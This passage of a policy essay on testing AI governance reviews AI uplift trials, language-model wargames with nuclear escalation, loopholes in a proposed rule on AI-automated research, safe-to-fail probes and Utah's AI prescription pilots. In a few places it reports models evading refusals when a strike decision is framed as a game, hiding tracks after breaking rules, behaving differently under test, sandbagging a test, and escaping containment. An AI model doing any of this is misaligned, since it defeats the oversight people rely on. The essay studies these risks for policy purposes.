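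These results overturn RAND's conclusion for written work, where AI now helps beginners a great deal, but not for laboratory work. However, the Active Site participants used models from mid-2025, which have long since been replaced by better ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, calls the pace of development extraordinary. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and months to publish will always describe an old model. A finding that AI gives little help therefore goes out of date quickly, while a finding that it helps a lot holds for longer, since later models will probably help at least as much.

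### Language models on every side

Language models can also play the attacker, or every role in a wargame. This is far cheaper than assembling people, and organisers can run hundreds of games in a few hours.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models play invented nations. Some games began with no crisis, some after an invasion and some after a cyberattack. Each day the models wrote up to 250 words of reasoning and chose their actions. A separate model then described the consequences, and its description became part of the next day's instructions. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to fall into arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

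Those models are now outdated, but newer ones looked worse. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models in charge of opposing states in a nuclear crisis, and in 95 percent of the games at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson, two analysts at the US nuclear weapons lab Lawrence Livermore, expected the same when they set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes three versions of the game. In the first, the model players set their own goals and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still backed down, but without staging demonstrations. In the third, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players launched nuclear weapons.

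Perhaps, then, earlier studies measured the effect of the instructions more than the tendencies of the models. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether this is so. Their players also wrote their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, and this difference might matter as much as the goal. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one crisis, changing only the goals and the form of the moves. Until somebody runs that experiment, nobody should quote the 95 percent as the tendency of language models in general.

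Rewording a crisis simulation, or merely running it again, changed language models' decisions in earlier research summarised in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same role, that of an armed state facing a rival that could not retaliate, and varied only the language of the instructions. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

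In War on the Rocks in April 2026, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie sensibly concluded that these games provide data about language models. They rejected the claims that the games prove AI will cause dangerous escalation and that AI could revolutionise wargaming by exploring strategic options cheaply and automatically. League and Dawson agree, but add that the data are worth having because the people who make strategic decisions will increasingly have AI advisers.

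### Five ways a machine-played game can mislead

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) goes further than Panda and Reddie. It argues that no wargame involving language models should inform planning or policy without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that people can safely rely on the game. It says that, for now, such games should be used only to test AI systems that might influence decisions. The paper names five failure modes, and examples of all five are easy to find or construct.

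The simplest misuse of these games is decision laundering, which means using the results to justify a decision already made. Suppose a ministry already wants a light reporting rule. It has models play AI companies in 500 games, the companies comply in 92 percent of them, and the ministry cites that figure in its official case for the rule. The ministry made its choice when it wrote the companies' instructions, but the minister can now present the figure as the reason for the rule, and no one is held responsible for the choice.

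Adjudication opacity means nobody can see why the umpire ruled as it did. A player who thinks a human umpire was unfair can ask for the reasons in the debrief and judge the answer. When a model describes the consequences of each move, as in the 2024 study, its explanation may not match how it reached the ruling. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using the practices of traditional wargame umpires to improve tests judged by an AI.

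Role collapse occurs when a model stops playing its particular character and falls back on a generic one. In November 2025 ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers in a game about a drilling platform near Svalbard. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports that the attachés and outside experts on Russia found its moves coherent. It combined armed coast guard ships with a protest to the United Nations, an export ban and staged film footage, which split the allies over how to respond. But it never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, and one expert observed that the Kremlin is not always logical and measured. The organisers' instructions penalised escalation and said little about Vladimir Putin's temperament, so ChatGPT played Russia as a generic, measured government.

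More capable models do not necessarily solve this. *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (2026) examined three simulated negotiations, two about trading limits and one about cutting electricity supply in an emergency, and found that models using their built-in reasoning drifted towards outcomes in which an authority decides. A model that looks for the best answer will tend to give much the same one each time, while real negotiators differ and some choose badly. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues argued in *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025) that models were rapidly approaching expert skill at strategic planning, but models can have that skill and still imitate people poorly.

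Escalation through adjudication happens when the umpire makes a conflict worse than the players' own moves would have. Suppose one nation moves two ships into port as a precaution, and the umpire's summary calls this a threatening deployment. The neighbours read only the summary, so they mobilise, the first nation responds, and by the third day they are at war. Anyone who counts violent moves afterwards will blame the players, although the umpire's summary started the war.

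The last of Matlin's five is a failure of strategic imagination. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was probably reciting history. A model asked to evade a new reporting rule might similarly repeat the tricks that companies have used against old ones. The list would still be useful, but officials should not assume it is complete.

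### What the results can support

A red team shows that a weakness exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it. In 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screening did very badly, but this does not mean that 96 percent of flights were in danger, because hardly any passengers try to smuggle such items. The number of weaknesses found also depends on how hard the team looks, so a reporting rule in which one team found ten loopholes is not necessarily worse than a rule in which a less thorough team found three.

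Organisers can roughly estimate how many loopholes red teams have missed by having two teams search the same draft separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 loopholes and the second finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's loopholes. If it also found half of all the loopholes, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 different ones, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate is too low if the teams think alike, because both will find the obvious loopholes and miss the same obscure ones. Two copies of the same language model would find mostly the same loopholes, so the estimate would suggest that few remain even in a bad draft.

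Repeating a game does not remove a model's bias, just as it does not correct a human umpire's faulty table. League and Dawson compare the bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes every weighing wrong by the same amount. If a simulated company reports honestly in 90 percent of 1,000 games, the margin of error is about two points either way, but real companies might still report honestly 40 percent of the time.

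Comparing the models with human players would help expose the bias, but researchers often lack a human baseline. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study in which eight models played out a dispute over Greenland, acknowledges that it had no direct human baseline and did not complete all 3,840 planned games. The attachés who played against ChatGPT as Russia also had no human player in that role for comparison. They could judge whether its behaviour looked plausible, which is a weaker test.

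Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever play as people do. Human players forget things, hold grudges against the facilitator and care about survival, which makes a game more like a real crisis. Models know too much and may not keep a secret. Cohen also cites a recent case in which OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and suggests that a model facing an impossible task may try to break the rules and hide its tracks. Doubting that models will ever play like people may be too sweeping, but these are good reasons not to let a model stand in for an ambassador today. They are much weaker objections to using a model as a red team, where willingness to try anything is an advantage.

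A model may also suspect that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Planners can check a machine-played game most easily when they already understand the subject. Defense One (2025) published a warning that the risks are greater when the question is unfamiliar, and greater still when the game is also new. A game about transformative AI has both problems. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) already uses language models to simulate the people and coalitions that AI policy affects. The results could suggest questions to ask real companies, but they should not replace the companies' answers.

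### How a company could obey the rule and defeat it

For the reporting question, the organisers could hire two or three tax lawyers, a few former AI company employees and a language model. The team may not lie, since the fines already address lying. It succeeds if it finds a way for a company to let AI do most of its research for six months while filing only true statements and giving the official no reason to act.

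The House bill leaves developers several ways to avoid reporting, because they must report only if they have evidence that a model can speed up research unprompted and believe the effects could be serious.

- An engineer starts every research run with a typed instruction. The model then never does anything unprompted, even if it works alone for the next three weeks.
- The company stops testing what its internal models can do for research, so it has no evidence. This is worse than useless, because the rule has now discouraged the tests that would have warned the company itself.
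- The company asks a friendly consultant whether the acceleration could affect national security. The consultant says no, and the company believes it.
- Researchers switch to a newer internal model that the Secretary of Commerce has not yet designated.

A simple threshold, such as requiring a report when AI does more than 50 percent of the research, closes these gaps but opens others. Suppose a company logs 1,000 research tasks a month and AI does 600 of them. If the engineers log each of their own 400 tasks as two smaller ones, the total rises to 1,400 and AI's share falls from 60 to 43 percent, though nobody has changed how they work. A yearly average can also hide months above the threshold, since a share of 20 percent for six months and 75 percent for the next six averages 47.5 percent. The company could also move its most automated projects to a foreign subsidiary, where they would count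 towards another company's total or not be counted at all.

Or the company could report far too much. It might file every week, attach thousands of pages of logs and describe each small tool as a possible acceleration. Banks and other financial businesses in the United States file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, often mainly to protect themselves, and investigators cannot read them all closely. An official who receives 50 alarming reports from one company will probably not treat the 51st as urgent.

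The drafters can block most of these moves. They can delete "unprompted", require a standard test every quarter whether or not the company expects a result, ask for facts instead of beliefs, and cover every model that a company uses internally. They can measure the share by computing power or staff time as well as by tasks, over a rolling month, and count subsidiaries. They can prevent flooding by requiring one page with the same five figures each time, signed by a named executive, and having the company keep the logs on site for inspectors.

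Then a second team should attack the new draft, because the corrections have weaknesses of their own. For example, a standard test gives companies a reason to train models that do badly on it, and a rolling month gives them 12 chances a year to argue about definitions. The team should also identify the easiest remaining way to evade the rule and estimate what it would take. If a company could do it with a few hours of legal work, the rule is not ready. If evasion would mean slowing its own research or moving hundreds of people abroad, most companies would probably find it easier to report.

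## How a safe-to-fail probe works

A red team can find ways around a reporting rule, but it can't show whether real companies would use them or how else they would respond to the rule. To learn that, officials have to try the rule on real companies in a way that does little damage if the rule turns out to be bad. Complexity theorists call such a trial a safe-to-fail probe.

### From forests to management

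The idea began in ecology. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) distinguished stability, the ability to return quickly to equilibrium after a disturbance, from resilience, the ability to absorb a large disturbance and survive, although populations may fluctuate widely.

Jones, Holling and Peterman (1975), in *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes*, applied this to policy. Designers of a fail-safe system, such as a nuclear power station or a flood dam, try to prevent any failure, while designers of a safe-fail system accept that something will go wrong and try to limit the damage. Their colleague W. C. Clark had coined both terms the year before.

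One of their examples was the spruce budworm, an insect that periodically devastates balsam fir. The outbreaks stop the fir from crowding out other trees. In New Brunswick, forest managers had suppressed the budworm for more than 25 years, but they knew a much worse outbreak would follow if their control ever failed.

Jones and colleagues used the simplest equations that produce a sudden collapse to illustrate how protection that makes a collapse rarer also makes it worse. In these equations, a system holds steady until the pressure on it passes a threshold, and then it drops. If *h* describes the size of the system's fold, the threshold is 2*h*³ and the drop is 3*h*. Doubling *h* therefore lets the system withstand eight times the pressure, but makes it fall twice as far when it collapses.

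Jones and colleagues did not fit these equations to any real forest, and the equations do not clearly favour safe-fail design. The threshold grows so much faster than the drop that the expected loss (the damage from a collapse times its probability) will usually shrink as *h* grows. They accepted this but declined to recommend minimising expected loss, partly because some collapses had become too damaging to accept at any probability.

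Jones and colleagues also worried that people would lose the chance to learn from failure. Engineers had always learned this way, but nobody could propose a trial nuclear plant and expect to learn from its failure. Geneticists had voluntarily stopped some experiments for the same reason. Jones and colleagues suggested fail-safe design for the parts of a system that people understand and control, and small, tolerable failures elsewhere so that people keep learning.

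Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, turned this into advice for managers. For complex situations, they recommend "probe, sense, respond", which means trying something small, watching what happens, and then encouraging or discouraging it. In a crisis, they recommend acting first and investigating afterwards rather than probing.

Their examples include eBay, which grew from an auction page on its founder's own website. They chose such cases after the companies had succeeded, so the cases don't show how often probing works. A less obvious example is Apollo 13, the damaged spacecraft whose crew would have died if engineers had not improvised a solution. That situation was not safe to fail, but the engineers could test ideas on the ground with the same materials the astronauts had. The experiment has to be safe, but Snowden says elsewhere that the problem itself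 may well be dangerous.

### Popper, Lindblom and Campbell

The philosopher Karl Popper defended small reforms in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that people who try to rebuild a whole society change so much at once that they can't tell which change caused which result. He wanted reformers to adjust one institution at a time, expect mistakes and look for them.

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, thought that competent administrators already did something similar. In his example, an official setting inflation policy would in theory rank every relevant value, list every possible policy and choose the best. In practice, the official compares a few familiar options, uses experience with earlier small steps to predict the results of the next one, and expects to repeat the process endlessly. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, argues that Lindblom's criticism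 of the comprehensive method has held up well.

His alternative depends on having past steps to draw on. Officials have decades of them for inflation but almost none for automated AI research. This is also a problem for Séb Krier's preference for muddling through on AI.

The psychologist Donald Campbell wanted reformers to learn more rigorously from the steps they took. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he describes how Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955. The next year there were 284, and the governor said the programme had saved 40 lives. But an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a milder one whatever the police do, and a longer record showed that deaths had fallen almost as much in some years without a crackdown. Deaths kept falling afterwards, though, and Campbell concluded that the crackdown had done some good.

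Governments are likely to regulate AI just after something alarming happens. If the following months are calmer, the new rule will look like a success.

One of Campbell's remedies was to introduce a reform in stages and draw lots for who goes first, so that the late starters serve as a comparison. This would help less than usual with AI companies because there are so few. If officials choose two companies out of four by lot, there are only six possible pairs, so even a perfect result, in which both early starters do better than both late ones, would come up by chance one time in six. Drawing lots would still stop companies from lobbying for a place in the later group.

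Campbell also noticed why officials avoid honest tests. Someone who has promised that a reform will work can't risk finding out that it doesn't. He called such people trapped administrators. He thought his most important suggestion was probably that officials and political parties should stress the seriousness of the problem instead of the merits of one solution. They could announce that they will try policy A and switch to policy B if A has not helped after a fixed period, so that a failed trial would be part of the plan.

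### How to run a set of probes

Snowden adds the idea of running several experiments at once, which Popper would probably have disliked. In *Safe-fail probes* (2007), published by his company, the Cynefin Co, he describes a workshop that deals with disagreement by testing the competing ideas. Anyone whose idea has even a remote chance of being true designs a small experiment consistent with it. The group estimates the cost of each proposal and criticises it, but drops one only if money is short. People then watch the results, strengthen the patterns they like and weaken the ones they don't.

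*Safe to fail probes*, a guide on the Cynefin wiki, suggests choosing targets by asking what we can change, where we could see the effect, and where we could readily strengthen a good result or weaken a bad one. It also recommends probes that contradict each other, and warns that "If some probes do not fail, you're playing it too safe."

A trial of a rule that officials have already decided to pass is not a safe-to-fail probe, even if the trial is small. Conversational Leadership's *Safe to fail probes* makes the same distinction.

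For the reporting question, officials could run three probes based on different beliefs about how companies behave. The details here are invented.

| Belief | Probe, lasting three months | Enlarge it if | Stop it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies count honestly when nobody punishes them for the answer. | Company A sends a confidential monthly figure for AI's share of its research, and a checker recounts a sample of the logs. | The two figures stay within five points of each other. | They differ by more than 15 points, or a figure leaks. |
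| Companies will shade any figure they work out themselves. | An inspector at company B measures the computing power that automated research uses. | The inspector spots a rise that the company had not mentioned. | After a month the inspector still can't separate research from product work. |
| Figures matter less than knowing the people. | An official spends the three months among company C's researchers and collects no figures. | The official hears about an important change before it is public. | Researchers stop talking freely. |

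Popper's objection still applies, because two probes on the same company could interfere with each other. If an inspector is already measuring computing power, the company may count its own tasks more carefully. Officials can avoid this by using a different company for each probe, but then they can't be sure whether a difference comes from the probe or from the company. If they have time, they could swap the probes between the companies for a second round.

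Snowden's followers disagree with him about whether organisers should decide in advance which signs would show that a probe is succeeding or failing. Snowden wants the effects to be observable but would drop the rule that organisers must know these signs beforehand. The form that Greg Brougham, a systems architect, describes in InfoQ's *Cynefin 101* includes both kinds of sign, along with plans for enlarging the probe and for damping it down.

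People who watch only for the signs on their list may well miss something else, which is a good reason for Snowden's view. But Campbell's trapped administrators would want to define success afterwards. Officials can set the signs in advance and also assign someone else to look for surprises. A guide to crises that Snowden and Alessandro Rancati wrote for the EU's Joint Research Centre (2021) recommends a separate crew, partly made up of troublemakers, to look for unintended consequences.

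Brougham also warns that stopping a probe may not undo its effects. If company A's figures leak, its rivals will still have them after the trial ends. The plan for stopping has to cover that too, for example by having the checker read the logs on the company's premises and take no copies.

Finally, one named official should decide, on a date set beforehand, whether to enlarge, change or end each probe. Brougham's form for complicated problems includes a reviewer, but his form for complex ones does not. This could be a serious gap in a government trial, because companies, ministers and the officials running the trial may all prefer to let it run on without a decision.

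### The arithmetic of small trials

A trial without accidents does not rule out rare ones. If an accident happens in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean cases, researchers can rule out only accident rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A hundred clean cases are compatible with a rate of 3 percent, and 3,000 are compatible with a rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean 10,000 accidents among 10 million users.

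The risk of a serious escape also grows with the number of probes. If each of 20 independent probes has a 1 percent chance of a serious escape, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent, each probe's chance must be below about 0.05 percent. Showing this by trial alone would take roughly 6,000 cases without an escape for each probe, far more than any small experiment provides. Organisers therefore can't establish that a probe is safe by running it. They need a separate reason to believe that the damage would be limited, for example because the probe runs on computers with no outside connection.

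Slow detection can turn a small harm into a large one. A harm that doubles every week grows 256-fold in eight weeks, but only 16-fold in four. The organisers can work out how long they have from the largest harm they could still put right. If a harm growing at this rate starts with one person and they could help 60, they have just under six weeks to notice it and stop it.

Together with Campbell's points about comparisons, these calculations give five conditions for a probe:

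- **Contained:** something other than the probe's own good record limits the worst damage it can do.
- **Reversible:** the organisers can restore the earlier situation, or at least compensate the people affected.
- **Noticed in time:** they can detect the harm and stop it before it outgrows their ability to repair it.
- **Informative:** what happens on a small scale says something about the larger one.
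- **Quick:** the result arrives while the technology it describes is still in use.

### Four AI cases

A reporting pilot meets most of these conditions easily. The worst likely damage is a leak of company secrets, which inspectors can limit by leaving the logs in place. Three months is only just short enough, because GovAI's figure for Anthropic's automated work rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months.

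It is hard to learn from a small pilot how a policy would work at full scale. Companies that volunteer are probably more cooperative than the rest. They also have little reason to cheat if the pilot carries no penalty, whereas a company has more reason to cheat when a real report could slow it down. Even without these biases, finding three honest companies would prove little. If 63 percent of companies would cheat, three chosen at random would still all be honest about 5 percent of the time.

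A pilot can test the counting much better, because that test doesn't depend on anyone being tempted to cheat. Two teams could each calculate AI's share of the same company's research from the same month of logs. If one gets 43 percent and the other gets 60, the definition needs more work.

A rule for chatbots looks like an even better candidate. Suppose a government is considering a rule that companion chatbots must end a conversation and offer a helpline when a user seems to be in danger. A company could apply the rule to a random half of its users and switch it off within minutes. With many thousands of users, it could also detect effects that a pilot with three companies would miss.

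But switching off the rule would not help someone already harmed by a chatbot abruptly ending the conversation. A few thousand cases without harm can't rule out a harm that affects one user in 5,000. Organisers would have to start with simulated conversations, then move to a small group of users, with people reading flagged conversations the same day. They would also need to monitor the half of users without the rule, since the existing service may do more harm than the new one.

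Releasing a model's weights can't be reversed, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Developers can instead release a model in stages, first as a service they control, then to selected researchers, and finally to everyone, but only the early stages are probes. Those stages don't test an important part of the danger, since people who use a model through a company's service usually can't retrain it to remove its safeguards. Outside testers could try that with the weights inside a secure laboratory.

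An irreversible release isn't necessarily dangerous. If equally capable models are already free to download, one more adds little risk. A developer could also release a weaker model first. That release would be permanent too, but the model's weakness would limit the harm. This approach meets the containment condition but gives less information about what people would do with a stronger model.

Self-improving AI systems make every condition harder to meet. Containment depends on the system not escaping, which may be what the experiment is meant to test. AISI has warned that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, so people may notice trouble late. If a system behaves well whenever it suspects a test, 3,000 clean runs are no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a run is real, and the 3/*n* rule no longer applies.

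A small trial may also fail to show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. In the growth model used earlier, the two cases reach two doublings of research output only 2.4 months apart, so a trial that stops there to stay safe will barely distinguish them.

Companies can still probe the arrangements around such systems. For example, a company could switch off its automated research for a weekend, possibly with an official watching, to see how long the shutdown takes, which jobs restart by themselves, and whether anyone can find all the running copies. If the drill failed, the company would lose a few days of work but would find a problem to fix before a real emergency.

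### When one failure is final

Probing works because people survive the failures and learn from them. Heino and colleagues (2024) use the word "ruin" for a loss from which recovery is impossible, and warn that people who neglect that possibility can feel falsely safe. Earlier successes don't make up for ruin, and even a small chance of it adds up when the risk is repeated. Taking a 1 percent chance of ruin 20 times gives an 18 percent chance of suffering it, and taking it 100 times gives a 63 percent chance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't be used to manage risks to humanity's survival, since nobody would be left to learn from the error.

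The usual reply is that people can probe at a scale too small to cause ruin. The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is expensive and slow. For example, companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, engineers designed engines and refineries around it, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021.

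Small early probes are safe partly because they involve too little of the technology to show what it will do. A trial with 500 users can't show what happens when most office workers depend on a single AI system, and by then the system is hard to remove.

Collingridge concluded that people should choose options they can correct cheaply and quickly after a mistake, and keep other options open, rather than try to forecast better. Officials can apply this to a reporting rule more easily than to AI itself, for instance by giving the rule an expiry date and letting the regulator change the definition without a new law. A rule can also become entrenched, because companies will hire staff and write software to comply with it and will then resist changes. This is another reason to try out the definition before everyone has built systems around it.

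### The danger of never trying

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought a society could be too careful, and had argued in an article that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), about whether the accident had proved him wrong. He thought it had not, because mistakes and accidents show that risk is part of life.

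In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he argues at length against the rule that nobody should try anything until somebody has proved it harmless. People mostly find out whether something is harmless by trying it, so the rule would forbid the trials that could provide the proof. Meanwhile, people would keep suffering from existing dangers. For example, if a hospital refuses an AI diagnostic tool until the tool makes no errors, its staff will continue to make diagnostic errors.

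Wildavsky also argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may have less experience of it. The budworm managers in New Brunswick did something similar, but they moved the risk into the future. He usually preferred resilience, the ability to recover and learn from errors, to trying to prevent every error. But he agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

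Wildavsky's argument for learning by trial and error is strongest when errors are many, separate and survivable, like the mistakes of different hospitals trying different tools. Errors are less likely to be separate with AI, because millions of people may use copies of one model, and a fault in it would appear everywhere at once. Small failures may also teach little about large ones. A company that has recovered from a hundred minor software faults has not necessarily learned how to handle a system that works against its operators.

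If people who fear ruin treat every experiment as potentially fatal, they will prevent the harmless ones along with the dangerous ones, without stopping the technology. Companies will go on deploying AI to very large numbers of people, which amounts to an experiment without a comparison group. A cautious government that gives up its small trial does not prevent this large one. Those who fear ruin can reply that somebody else's dangerous experiment doesn't make one's own safe. That is a strong argument against testing AI self-improvement by letting it run for a while, but it has little force against a shutdown drill, which adds almost no danger.

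The two sides mostly disagree about whether anyone can limit the worst outcome of a particular probe before it starts. For the reporting rule, officials can do that fairly well, so Wildavsky's warning applies more than the fear of ruin. If they skip the pilot to avoid an embarrassing failure, they will first test the rule on every company at once, possibly in the weeks after an emergency, when there is little time to debate how to count.

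## What small policy experiments on AI have shown

Several governments have tried AI rules on a small scale before writing permanent ones. Utah's programme comes closest to a planned experiment. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with the relevant regulator not to enforce a state rule against one company for up to a year. In return, the company reports what happens. This is a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try a product under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed.

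### Prescription renewals in Utah

In October 2025 the office signed a contract with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, and the prescription renewal service opened the following January. Patients who have run out of a long-term medicine prove their identity, photograph the label and answer the AI's questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The AI then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the service covers 192 drugs. The state promised not to enforce its licensing rules against the company for these renewals, but patients kept their right to sue.

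Doctors supervise less as the pilot goes on. The table sets the renewal pilot beside a later one for acne.

| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Doctors check a sample | 5 to 10 percent a month | About 10 percent |
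| Score needed to move on | None in the original contract | 95 percent agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events |
| Published results | Five months of the first stage | None |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. This is a weakness because officials could decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

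Results from the first five months of Doctronic's Utah pilot came out in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the doctor who checked those cases agreed 91 percent of the time. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two approved the renewal.

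The second figure is biased in the AI's favor, because second doctors reviewed only the cases that the first doctors had questioned, so their reviews could only raise the score. If they had also checked the renewals that the first doctors approved, and had questioned 9 percent of them, both doctors would have approved only 83 percent of renewals. Under the 95 percent rule in the acne pilot, Doctronic would have failed on the first doctors' figure and passed on the combined one. A reporting rule that let companies choose how to count would have the same problem.

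The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been overly cautious in 31 percent of them. Across all cases, the first doctor agreed with the AI about 85 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements were probably harmless. Too much caution takes up some of a patient's time, while a wrong renewal could do much more harm.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside red team found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

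The absence of incidents shows that the AI and a doctor together did no obvious harm. It is weaker evidence about the AI alone, since a doctor approved every renewal. Even 250 renewals by the AI alone, with no incidents, could rule out only harm rates above about 1.2 percent.

The office also admitted it had no robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's founders argue that easier renewals would stop people from going without medicine, and the state could test this by comparing pharmacy records. If more people apply than the pilot can take, officials could choose participants at random and check whether they miss fewer doses than the applicants turned away. The contract includes no such comparison.

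### How the pilot changed

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, to suspend the pilot immediately. The members complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. The American College of Physicians (ACP) later made a similar objection to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time.

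The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that officials could cancel the pilot at any time. It also said that the board members should have made their recommendation in a public meeting. The state had the better argument about the immediate danger, because the board's fears mostly concerned stages that had not begun. But officials could easily have consulted the board before launch. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

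Officials then tightened the pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total before doctors could stop approving each one in advance. It now needs 250 in each group of drugs, and the office must still agree. This is an improvement because, if 2 percent of renewals were for blood thinners, a total of 250 would have included only about five of them. The contract sorts its drugs into roughly nine classes, and if those are the groups, the company now needs about 2,250 prescriptions.

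The office also removed two drugs, the headache medicine butalbital and the heart-rhythm medicine flecainide. It has started an independent evaluation, which addresses a criticism that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, made in March. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises her concerns. Mello also objected that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The office now says that companies may not broadly disclaim it. The state lists Mello as an adviser.

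Officials have learned a good deal from the experiment about how to supervise an AI system, but little about whether this one is safe without supervision. The contract's first year ended in October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the office.

### The acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals, which continue a treatment that a doctor chose, and let an AI choose a treatment. Adults photograph their faces in an app made by Nolla Health, answer questions, and can get a first prescription for acne within about 15 minutes. The AI may select only from a short list of creams and gels. It must turn away people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

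ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks. The AI then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients for at least eight weeks, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. Finally, a doctor checks a monthly sample of 10 percent and every case involving a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last. With monthly samples, an error that starts just after a check could continue for four weeks before anyone sees it.

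The requirement of 95 percent agreement is reasonably strict. If doctors would agree with an AI system 90 percent of the time in the long run, it has about a 6 percent chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100. If they would agree with it 95 percent of the time, its chance is about 62 percent.

The requirement of no serious adverse events catches much less. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that 500 patients will pass without a case. The list of creams and gels protects patients more than the counting does, because it limits the harm a wrong choice can cause. After a serious adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. This is a good stopping rule because it works automatically and returns the pilot to a stage officials already know how to run.

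Neither the state nor Nolla Health has published results yet. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases, but officials will learn more from the first 100 patients. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. Both pilots therefore depend partly on continued restraint by the FDA, which has not formally approved either one.

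Utah also wants to run many more pilots. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, officials asked for help assessing about 40 new proposals. If 40 pilots each had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be about 33 percent. Officials who want the programme to continue should tell the public about this risk before a failure happens.

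### Sandboxes in Europe and the United States

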